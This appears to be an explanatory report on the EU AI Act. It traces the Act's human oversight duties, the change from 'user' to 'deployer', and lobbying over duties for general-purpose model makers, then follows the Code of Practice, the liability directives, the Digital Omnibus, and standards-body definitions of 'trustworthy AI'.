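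The red lines fared better than Metzinger could have expected in 2019. Although the phrase was removed from the voluntary guidelines, legislators later banned some of the same practices. Article 5 of the Act prohibits harmful social scoring and, with exceptions, the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, among other practices. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act requires disclosure, rather than a ban, for AI that hides what it is. It excludes military systems and so does not cover autonomous weapons.

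### "Human-centric and trustworthy" in Article 1

The first article of the Commission's 2021 proposal only listed the law's contents and did not include the phrase "human-centric and trustworthy AI". The European Parliament added a statement of purpose in June 2023, and negotiators kept and expanded it. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, and supporting innovation.

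The words "human-centric" and "trustworthy" in Article 1 impose no duties of their own; the duties are in later articles. The words are more likely to affect how those duties are interpreted, because EU courts read unclear provisions in light of a law's purpose. For example, a vendor's scan reader might let a radiologist reject a result but give her no way of judging when she should. A court would then have to decide whether she can "effectively" oversee it, as Article 14 requires. Her lawyer could argue that a law promoting human-centric AI must require more than a button for rejecting results. The vendor's lawyer could respond that the same sentence in Article 1 also mentions uptake and innovation.

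The recitals have less legal force than the articles, since a court cannot use a recital to depart from an article. Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven requirements, which it calls "non-binding ethical principles", and explains what each means except accountability.

The Parliament's 2023 text went further. It added an article requiring everyone with duties under the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles for all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The six were the expert group's seven requirements without accountability. This would have been a real obligation, though a soft one whose breach would have been difficult to prove. The negotiators removed the article, and the principles ended up in the recital and in the provisions on voluntary codes. This is the clearest case of the group's vocabulary nearly creating a general duty.

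The Commission's 2021 proposal did give "trustworthiness" legal effect in one provision, which would have banned public authorities from using AI to score the trustworthiness of individuals in certain harmful ways. An authority might have escaped the ban by saying that its system measured something else, such as reliability or risk. The final version drops the word, which makes the rule stronger, and also covers private companies.

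### Oversight by the provider and the deployer

The guidelines treated human oversight as a single requirement for anyone developing or using AI. The Act divides it. Article 14 requires that a high-risk system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must make it possible for them to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
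- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the people who oversee a system for its deployer need training and support as well as competence and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it seems to present a risk.

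Article 14 allows the provider to build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor of the scan reader could program the tool to flag uncertain images, or it could write in the manual that a second radiologist should check every scan. The second option costs the vendor almost nothing and the hospital a great deal. Article 9 limits this choice by requiring providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. How strictly authorities apply that limit will probably matter more to the hospital than the wording of Article 1.

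A hospital that assigns an untrained junior doctor to supervise an AI tool breaks Article 26, and a vendor whose tool nobody could supervise breaks Article 14. The Act puts these duties on organisations, so it does not fine an employed radiologist for missing an error, though she could still face a negligence claim.

The Act does not require proof that human oversight works. The provider of a tool that reads medical images, for example, must enable radiologists to remain aware of automation bias, but does not have to show that they catch the tool's mistakes. The strictest oversight rule, which has no equivalent for medical images, applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

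### From "user" to "deployer"

The term for an organisation that uses an AI system changed between drafts. The expert group's 2018 draft distinguished "developers, deployers and users". The Commission's 2020 White Paper also used "deployer", and argued that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. For risks that arise during use, that would often be the deployer. The 2021 proposal called the same organisation the "user". The Parliament restored "deployer" in 2023, and the final Act kept it.

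The new name, "deployer", made the law easier to read. In everyday language, the user of software that reads medical scans is the radiologist, and the user of a chatbot is whoever types the questions. Under the 2021 proposal, the "user" of the scan-reading software would normally have been the hospital, and a person chatting at home would not have counted as a user. But the Parliament's definition of a deployer was almost word for word the Commission's definition of a user, so the new name did not change who the law covered.

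The duties grew between 2021 and 2024. The Commission proposed that users follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that any input data they controlled was relevant, but it let them organise oversight as they saw fit. The final Act adds a duty to assign competent people to oversight. It also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system, to tell people that AI is involved in decisions about them, and to explain those decisions on request.

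The order of events suggests that the change from "user" to "deployer" did not produce the new duties, although "deployer" sounds more like someone making a choice and "user" more like a customer. The Council added the requirement for competent overseers to its version in December 2022, while still writing "user". The Parliament introduced "deployer" together with several of the other duties, but it could have attached them to either word. Its members wanted more protection for people affected by AI, which is enough to explain why they added those duties.

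These additions give the patient in the hospital example only limited protection. The duties to assess fundamental rights, inform people and explain decisions apply to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A scan reader is not normally on that list and counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The hospital will eventually have to give the radiologist the training and authority to overrule the tool, but the AI Act will not require it to explain to the patient what part the tool played in missing her tumour.

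## Lobbying records on the AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed duties on the vendor of the scan reader and on the hospital, but none on the AI laboratory that might have supplied the vendor's underlying general-purpose model. Whether the laboratory should also have duties became one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the AI Act. Enough of that lobbying is now public to compare what companies asked for with what legislators wrote.

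### What the records can prove

A meeting register lists who met a politician or official, when, and roughly on what subject. It proves access but doesn't record what anyone said. The EU's registers are also incomplete. For most of the negotiations, only members of the European Parliament (MEPs) with a formal role in a law had to publish their meetings, and the Commission published only those of its most senior people.

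A position paper shows what a company wanted on a particular date, though it may have asked for more than it expected to get. Minutes and emails that authorities release on request can show what the company said in private. But the requester chooses what to ask for and which passages to quote, and such requests don't cover individual MEPs' meetings. None of these records proves by itself that a company changed the law.

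Responses to public consultations are easier to compare, because everyone answers the same questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, all from organisations with a base in the EU. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of them. Respondents rated the importance of six possible legal requirements, including human oversight and clear liability rules, from 1 to 5. After statistical adjustment, the average rating was 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. The gap between business and the rest was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

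Business wanted weaker rules than other groups, but on average still rated binding requirements as important. Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences, not influence. None of the questions they used covered which company in the chain should carry a duty, which is what companies mostly argued about later.

### The case for regulating uses

The White Paper had defined high-risk AI by sector and intended use. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) points out that this approach came out of debates about an earlier kind of automated system, and that the 2021 proposal was already out of date when it appeared. Unlike software built to read scans, a large language model can have thousands of uses, most of which its maker never hears about.

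When the Council began to draft rules for general-purpose AI systems in 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. TIME later obtained it, and Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* summarises it. The company wanted the strictest requirements to apply only to firms that deliberately used AI for high-risk purposes. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. OpenAI also described its existing controls, such as policies against especially risky uses and monitoring of customers' applications. A spokesperson told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for this overview, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the statement.

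Others made similar requests that autumn. *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), from the software industry association BSA and its allies, urged policymakers to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the American government also objected to the draft, warning that suppliers "may have limited visibility on the subsequent use" of their systems, so managing the risks would sometimes be impossible.

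Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall on companies further down the supply chain. *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting in which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Google later compared rules for advanced models to inspecting how a factory builds a car when one could simply crash-test the car.

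The argument is that risk depends on use, and that only the company choosing the use can assess the risk. This is partly right, because an AI laboratory doesn't know how many scans a hospital processes or how tired its radiologists are, and it could never assess every product that someone might build on its model.

But some faults are present in every product built on the same model. If a model confidently invents medical findings, the laboratory is usually in the best position to retrain it and may be the only company that knows what went into the training data. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues for dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Model makers control the design and training and can foresee general problems such as disinformation, while deployers control the setting in which people use the system. The companies'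 argument therefore supports giving the vendor and the hospital some duties, but not exempting the laboratory.

In this debate, the companies also used "deployer" more loosely than the Act does. They meant everyone who turned a model into an application or used one, including the vendor, which the Act calls a provider. Their proposal would have left most of the work with the vendor and some with the hospital, and did not directly concern the radiologist.

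### Requests and drafts from 2021 to 2024

The following table compares the requests with the successive texts of the Act. The Council wrote of general-purpose "systems" in its drafts and the Parliament wrote of "foundation models", but both had products such as GPT-3 in mind.

| Date | Text | Who would have carried duties for a general-purpose model | What companies and their allies wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
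| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nobody for the model itself; the vendor, if its own product was high-risk | In the 2020 consultation, binding rules, but weaker ones than other groups wanted |
| November 2021 | Council draft under the Slovenian presidency | Nobody for the model itself, now in express terms; whoever gave it a high-risk purpose | The position that companies defended the following year |
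| May 2022 | Council draft under the French presidency | The model's maker, under some of the high-risk requirements, if others might use the model for high-risk purposes | September: OpenAI and trade associations wanted the makers left out; October: the US government opposed risk-management duties for them |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | The maker, but only after the Commission had adapted the requirements; no duties if the maker had ruled out high-risk uses in good faith | March 2023: Microsoft wanted rules for applications only |
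| June 2023 | Parliament's position | The maker, directly, with further duties for generative models | Autumn 2023: Google and Microsoft wanted rules for the most capable models at most; Aleph Alpha wanted rules for applications only |
| June 2024 | AI Act as adopted | The maker: documentation and copyright duties for most models, and risk management for the most powerful | Mistral and Aleph Alpha said they could live with the result |

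The Council first gave duties to model makers in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its success cannot explain that change, though it helps explain why the subject became so urgent afterwards. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

The exception in the December 2022 text is a rare case in which a company could have shifted a duty through its own wording. If a laboratory's instructions had prohibited customers from using its model for anything high-risk, and it had no good reason to expect misuse, the duties would have fallen on any vendor who ignored the instructions. OpenAI already had policies of roughly this kind. The exception was dropped during the final negotiations.

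Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) concluded that lobbying had worked, since the Council and the Parliament had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI. That conclusion was premature, because four months later the Parliament voted to impose duties directly on model makers. But the group was right about how much pressure companies were applying.

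### Who met whom in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory also produced the most widely cited meeting counts. It campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and wants legislators to learn from how they have shut out tobacco companies. These aims affect what the group infers from the counts, but they don't make its arithmetic wrong.

By 12 October 2023, MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI that year. Corporate Europe Observatory classed 185 of them, or 67%, as meetings with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. About one in ten was with civil society. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. That month, the two MEPs leading the negotiations proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings in March, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

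The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Of the 97 meetings on AI that its senior officials held in 2023, the group counted 84 (87%) with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share for the same year at 78%. The group does not explain the difference, but the later figure may also cover months after the first count.

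Companies ask for more meetings when a proposal threatens them, so heavy lobbying will often come before a compromise even if it changes nobody's mind. In June 2023 the Parliament dropped a proposal to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, and the campaigners attribute this to the lobbying. But Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, had objected that the proposal would cover many harmless activities, and the lead negotiators needed votes from the right.

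Documents that the group obtained from the Swedish government show that Meta sent member states a 134-page table of the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, with a fourth column for "Meta's suggestion". They also show that Microsoft circulated a paper on 13 October 2023 responding to a new plan for sorting models into tiers, four days before the press reported the plan. Microsoft apparently had inside information about confidential talks and could adjust its requests before a small charity would have heard of the plan.

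### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two European start-ups may have achieved more through lobbying than the large American companies. One of them, Mistral, a French developer of language models, was only months old and had 22 employees. Its lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was France's minister for digital affairs. A year later he helped to organise an open letter from 150 companies, warning that the Parliament's rules would bring "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks".

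Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had twelve meetings with ministers, state secretaries and the chancellor between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate how models are applied, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the German government took up this point. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that model makers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance.

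This is better evidence of influence than a meeting count because it includes a specific request, access to the people who could grant it, and a matching government position. The founder of another French start-up, Dust, boasted after a dinner with President Macron that he could say something one week and hear it announced the next.

Still, France and Germany may already have been inclined to agree with the companies, since both wanted a domestic AI industry. An internal German economy ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because of the media attention. The German government might have opposed strict rules for models even if Aleph Alpha had never asked it to.

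The three governments had wanted codes of conduct in place of law. In December 2023 the negotiators instead agreed on binding duties for model makers, though much lighter ones than the Parliament had wanted. Mistral's director called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine.

### Which requests succeeded

The large American companies had made detailed requests in the autumn of 2023, which can be compared with the Act one by one.

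| Request | Who made it | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Google | Duties for general-purpose models generally, with more for the most capable, whatever the use |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | No general duty to hire outside evaluators, but the Commission may appoint experts to examine a model |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted |
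| Limit the disclosure of AI to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft; Google | Refused: providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark generated text |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly refused: makers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content |
| Drop or narrow environmental reporting | Google, Meta, Microsoft | Partly granted: makers document energy use, but not wider environmental effects |
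| Let companies judge internally whether a system is high-risk | Microsoft | Partly granted: a company may decide on limited grounds that its system is not high-risk, but must document the decision and register the system |

The companies' biggest success was probably the omission of a rule the Parliament had wanted, which would have required every maker of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Under the final Act, only makers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes these models as a narrower group with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In early 2024 campaigners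 thought that only GPT-4 qualified, but many newer models do.

In the hospital's case, the laboratory must therefore tell the vendor about the model's capabilities and limits, so that the vendor can meet its own duties. If the model is below the threshold, the laboratory does not have to assess the dangers itself. A vendor that retrains the model may also become a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

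Whether lobbying succeeded depends on the starting point. The final Act spared model makers many of the duties in the Parliament's text of June 2023, but it shifted duties onto them compared with the 2021 proposal, which is the opposite of what they had asked for.

Critics sometimes call this outcome regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use the term more strictly, only when industry influences policymakers through an identifiable mechanism and the resulting policy harms the public interest. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, mainly about the United States. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel of influence. In 13, they named direct advocacy.

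One European interviewee said capture could look like removing requirements from developers and leaving them on deployers. Another pointed to attempts to weaken the AI Act by raising the computing threshold. However, most interviewees did not think American policy had been captured. The sample is small and includes nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues also cite an interviewee's figure of 77% for industry's share of senior Commission meetings, but they source it to Corporate Europe Observatory, so it does not independently confirm that group's counts.

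Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and see a threat to the rule of law. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable source for identifying methods of influence, but they are less useful for judging how often those methods succeed, because journalists rarely write about failed lobbying.

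### The Code of Practice

The Act states the model makers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to standards or a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led about 1,000 participants in drafting the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the makers of models with systemic risk.

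Lobbying continued as the duties were worked out in the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model makers could attend special workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The third draft had also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies must always assess to a list of additional risks to consider. The final version requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Company pressure is a plausible reason for this choice of risks, but many safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on extreme dangers.

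The code brought back external evaluations, which Microsoft had wanted out of the law. Companies that sign the safety chapter must generally have independent evaluators assess their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Microsoft signed the code anyway, as did OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

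A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The model makers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament reported that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models.

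### Two liability directives

The Commission proposed two directives on the same day in September 2022. One revised the old rules on defective products and became law. The other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault and was never adopted.

The revised Product Liability Directive is fairly favourable to the patient with the missed tumour. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury, a court can presume the point she has shown to be likely. The court can also order the vendor to disclose evidence. The maker of a defective component is liable too. That could include the laboratory if the fault lay in its model, although no court has yet decided such a case. Neither company can use a disclaimer to avoid liability to her.

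The AI Liability Directive would have helped in cases that product liability does not cover, such as a claim against an employer whose hiring software discriminated. A victim would still have had to show fault, for example that the employer ignored the software's instructions. But the court could then have presumed that the fault led to the software's decision, and it could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

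The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules were enough. Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of helping the large technology companies, although he had opposed strict treatment of general-purpose AI two years earlier. The directive would have made claims against both developers and users easier, so its withdrawal benefited both rather than shifting liability from developers to users. It disadvantaged people who suffer harm that the product rules do not cover.

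### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the 2026 amendment and delayed the high-risk duties. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now begin in December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices.

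The sequence is consistent with companies having obtained the delay by asking for it. The official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which was true. But companies had also used the missing standards to argue for a delay, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The companies got only part of what they requested, because the amendment did not pause the duties on model makers.

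In the text, the European Union does acknowledge business influence on another change. It justifies the weaker duty on staff training partly by "experience shared by stakeholders", whom it does not name. The Commission had proposed removing this duty from companies and having governments encourage training instead, but the Parliament and the Council kept a reduced duty for companies. They also kept the requirement to register systems that a company has decided are not high-risk, but shortened the form.

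The amendment also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, while a provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended for this, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A developer can therefore be responsible for a use it never intended, which is very close to the principle that companies resisted in 2022.

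People who think the Act is too strict were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time.

### The words in the requests

In the passages that campaigners and journalists have quoted, companies hardly ever use the four terms to argue about who should carry a duty. They call requirements "burdensome" or "disproportionate", ask for "flexibility" or "feasible" rules, and speak of a "risk-based approach". After meeting French and Italian officials and industry representatives in October 2023, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, asked for "innovation-friendly" regulation. Critics selected these quotations, and the full papers may well open with a paragraph about responsible AI. Searching all the released documents,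 starting with Meta's 134 pages, would be a better test.

Legislators used the official vocabulary more often. The 2025 code repeats the aim of promoting human-centric and trustworthy AI. The Commission also presented the proposed AI Liability Directive as a way to encourage trustworthy AI, but still withdrew it.

The term "risk-based" is more likely to have helped companies. The Commission had already used it to describe its own approach in 2020, so companies did not introduce it into the debate. Corporate Europe Observatory thought Habeck was echoing technology companies when he used the phrase, but he could equally have been echoing the Commission. Companies did offer their own interpretation of the term, arguing that risk belongs to applications and never to models. The Parliament responded by attaching risk to the models themselves, as the final Act does in its category of "systemic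 risk".

The phrase "risk-based approach" reappeared in 2026, when the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus and assured the public that the measures kept the Act's approach. The amendment uses the same approach to justify a narrower definition of "safety component", one of the concepts used to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The new definition leaves out systems that serve only convenience or efficiency. In a lift, for example, software that predicts which floors will be busy would not count as a safety component, while software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would. Whether software counts depends largely on the manufacturer's own statement of what it is for.

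## Standards committees and the meaning of "trustworthy"

The AI Act requires vendors of software that reads medical scans to make it accurate, robust and open to effective human oversight. It does not set an acceptable error rate or a test for whether a radiologist's oversight is effective. Technical committees are supposed to supply that detail, so the definitions they agree on can affect what vendors have to do.

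### From a committee draft to presumed compliance

The European Commission begins by sending a formal request to a standards organisation. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021.

Experts in the committee's working groups draft the standards and try to reach consensus. Anyone who arrives with a finished text has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that the work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can then submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

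When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and then hold a formal vote. Only these bodies can vote, and they first consult "mirror committees" at home. A multinational can join the mirror committee of every country where it has a branch, while a small firm will usually join one. The EU also funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote. The consumer group, ANEC, probably comes closest to representing the patient with the missed tumour. When the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, seven of its officials were registered as observers, who also cannot vote.

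The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Suppose a cited standard required vendors to display the scan reader's confidence in each result and to test whether radiologists understand the display. A vendor that did both would not have to argue from first principles that its tool allows effective oversight. An authority that disagreed would have to show why following the standard was not enough. The vendor would still have the duty, but the committee would have largely decided what it involved. The patient could still sue, but she would find it harder to prove that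 the vendor had broken a mandatory safety rule.

### Four approaches to trustworthiness

The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The notes list characteristics that may matter, depending on the setting, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology, repeats the definition almost word for word.

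The ISO/IEC definition is close to the older meaning in computer security, where a trustworthy system does what people expect of it. "Verifiable" is a useful addition because it requires a vendor to have evidence rather than rely on its reputation. But the definition does not specify whose expectations count. A hospital manager may expect an AI scan reader to save time, while the patient expects it to find her tumour. Unlike the EU expert group, ISO and IEC did not include lawfulness in the definition.

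According to the notes, "trustworthy" can describe an organisation as well as a product, but they do not specify which organisation has to meet the expectations. ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes between AI producers, providers and customers, and it defines "accountable" as answerable for actions, decisions and performance. But because it is a vocabulary standard, it assigns no duties to any of them.

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems instead of giving a single definition. Such a system works reliably for its intended purpose, is safe, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, and is "accountable and transparent". It is also fair, with harmful bias kept under control, and people can understand how it works and what its output means. Organisations are supposed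 to balance these characteristics against one another.

"Accountable" differs from the other terms because software cannot answer to anybody. NIST addresses this elsewhere in the framework by asking an organisation's executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. That comes closer to naming a responsible party, but the vendor's executives and the hospital's could each assume that a particular risk was the other's responsibility. Tabassi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describes the framework as voluntary, and NIST is now revising it.

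CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023, so JTC 21 inherited the international definition. The committee has also been working on a two-part "AI trustworthiness framework". One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. Outsiders cannot easily follow changes to the wording. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body.

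| Document | What makes AI trustworthy | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably | None in the definition |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The same | None in the definition; the standard describes roles separately |
| NIST framework | Seven characteristics | None in the list; executives, in the part on governance |
| JTC 21's trustworthiness framework | Logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness | The provider, because the AI Act names it |

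All four concentrate on properties of a system. In Europe this is partly deliberate. According to the European Commission, under its checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The omission does little harm there because the Act already makes the provider responsible for ensuring that a high-risk system has the required properties, whereas NIST's list has no such law behind it.

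Some companies now want to stop treating trust as a property of the system. Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, which the German digital industry association published after a workshop in February 2026, calls trust "a managed outcome" that comes from oversight and governance "rather than from the intrinsic qualities of a model or vendor". This answers the philosophers' complaint that "trustworthy AI" makes people forget the humans involved. But it also shifts attention from the vendor to the business using the system, which may suit some of Bitkom's members. Bitkom does acknowledge that "responsible AI" is not a legal term in the AI Act, and connects it with the Act's binding duties.

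### IBM's comments and NIST's plan

An earlier NIST document, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), is a plan for the American government's role in developing AI standards. Readers can compare a company's requests with the drafts written before and after them. A presidential order had already called for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems, so commenters did not have to introduce the word "trustworthy."

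In its first submission, a response to NIST's request of 1 May 2019, IBM advised against creating technical standards yet, because they might hold back innovation. It wanted NIST to work on shared definitions, data sets and measurements, and to convene stakeholders to write an "AI accountability framework". IBM also referred NIST to the EU's new ethics guidelines, so in this case an American company was passing European vocabulary to its own government.

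NIST published a draft plan on 2 July. In a letter of 19 July, IBM (2019) welcomed the inclusion of "many ideas that IBM has long championed" and proposed five additions. NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August.

| What IBM wanted to add | What NIST did |
|---|---|
| A NIST-led effort to create an AI accountability framework | Did not recommend one, but added "accountability" to a list of trustworthy characteristics |
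| Practical, outcome-based standards that allow innovation and competition | Did not add the text; the draft already preferred performance-based requirements |
| New privacy standards that supplement NIST's Privacy Framework and are not independent efforts | Added a softer version, that they should be "consistent with" that framework |
| A public catalogue of data and data formats used by government and industry | Did not add it |
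| Use cases that document fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency | Did not add these, but asked for the practical implications for people affected |

The privacy footnote is the best evidence of IBM's influence, because the new sentence appears where IBM suggested and makes nearly the same point. NIST also added "data sets" to a recommendation about measuring trustworthiness, as IBM's first proposed addition would have done. But NIST had its own reasons to promote its Privacy Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* (2019) reports that more than 40 organisations commented on the draft. Any of them could have made similar suggestions.

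IBM's proposed text does not mention who would be accountable, although the accountability framework sounds like the most important request. The text lists fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency, all of which describe systems. NIST's 2023 framework covered similar topics, but by then Congress had ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so IBM's request may have helped but was not the only cause.

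A change that IBM did not request in its letter has more to do with responsibility. In the draft, NIST left "system owners" to decide which risks to accept, reduce or avoid. The final version refers to "system owners and users", acting within existing regulations and policies. In a hospital, the new wording could include the radiologist. The plan was not binding on companies or doctors, so the change did not shift any legal duty, but it widened the group that NIST expected to make decisions about risk.

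A reviewer of the draft, apparently for the Transportation Security Administration, wrote on the page about ethics, governance and privacy standards, "Does this include liability assignment?" The main text of the final plan does not mention liability.

### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name, then added a few people from conference profiles and similar pages. They found 143 people who said they were involved, or whom others clearly described as involved.

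Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. American firms supplied nearly a quarter, but a few sent several people each, including Microsoft and IBM, which each sent four.

The list was incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to expect bias in who reported being a member. That seems too confident, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. Grouping consultants with corporations also matters, because consultants need not disclose their clients and it is unclear how many work for large technology companies. Corporations alone made up 38% of the list.

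The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit organisations, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said there were more than 200 registered experts and acknowledged that most still came from industry, which it described as normal for highly technical work. But a year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025.

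The two replies may differ because the membership changed or because they categorized members differently. An independent consultant might count as corporate in the first tally and as non-industry in the second. The Commission did not give the response rate, and the results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check.

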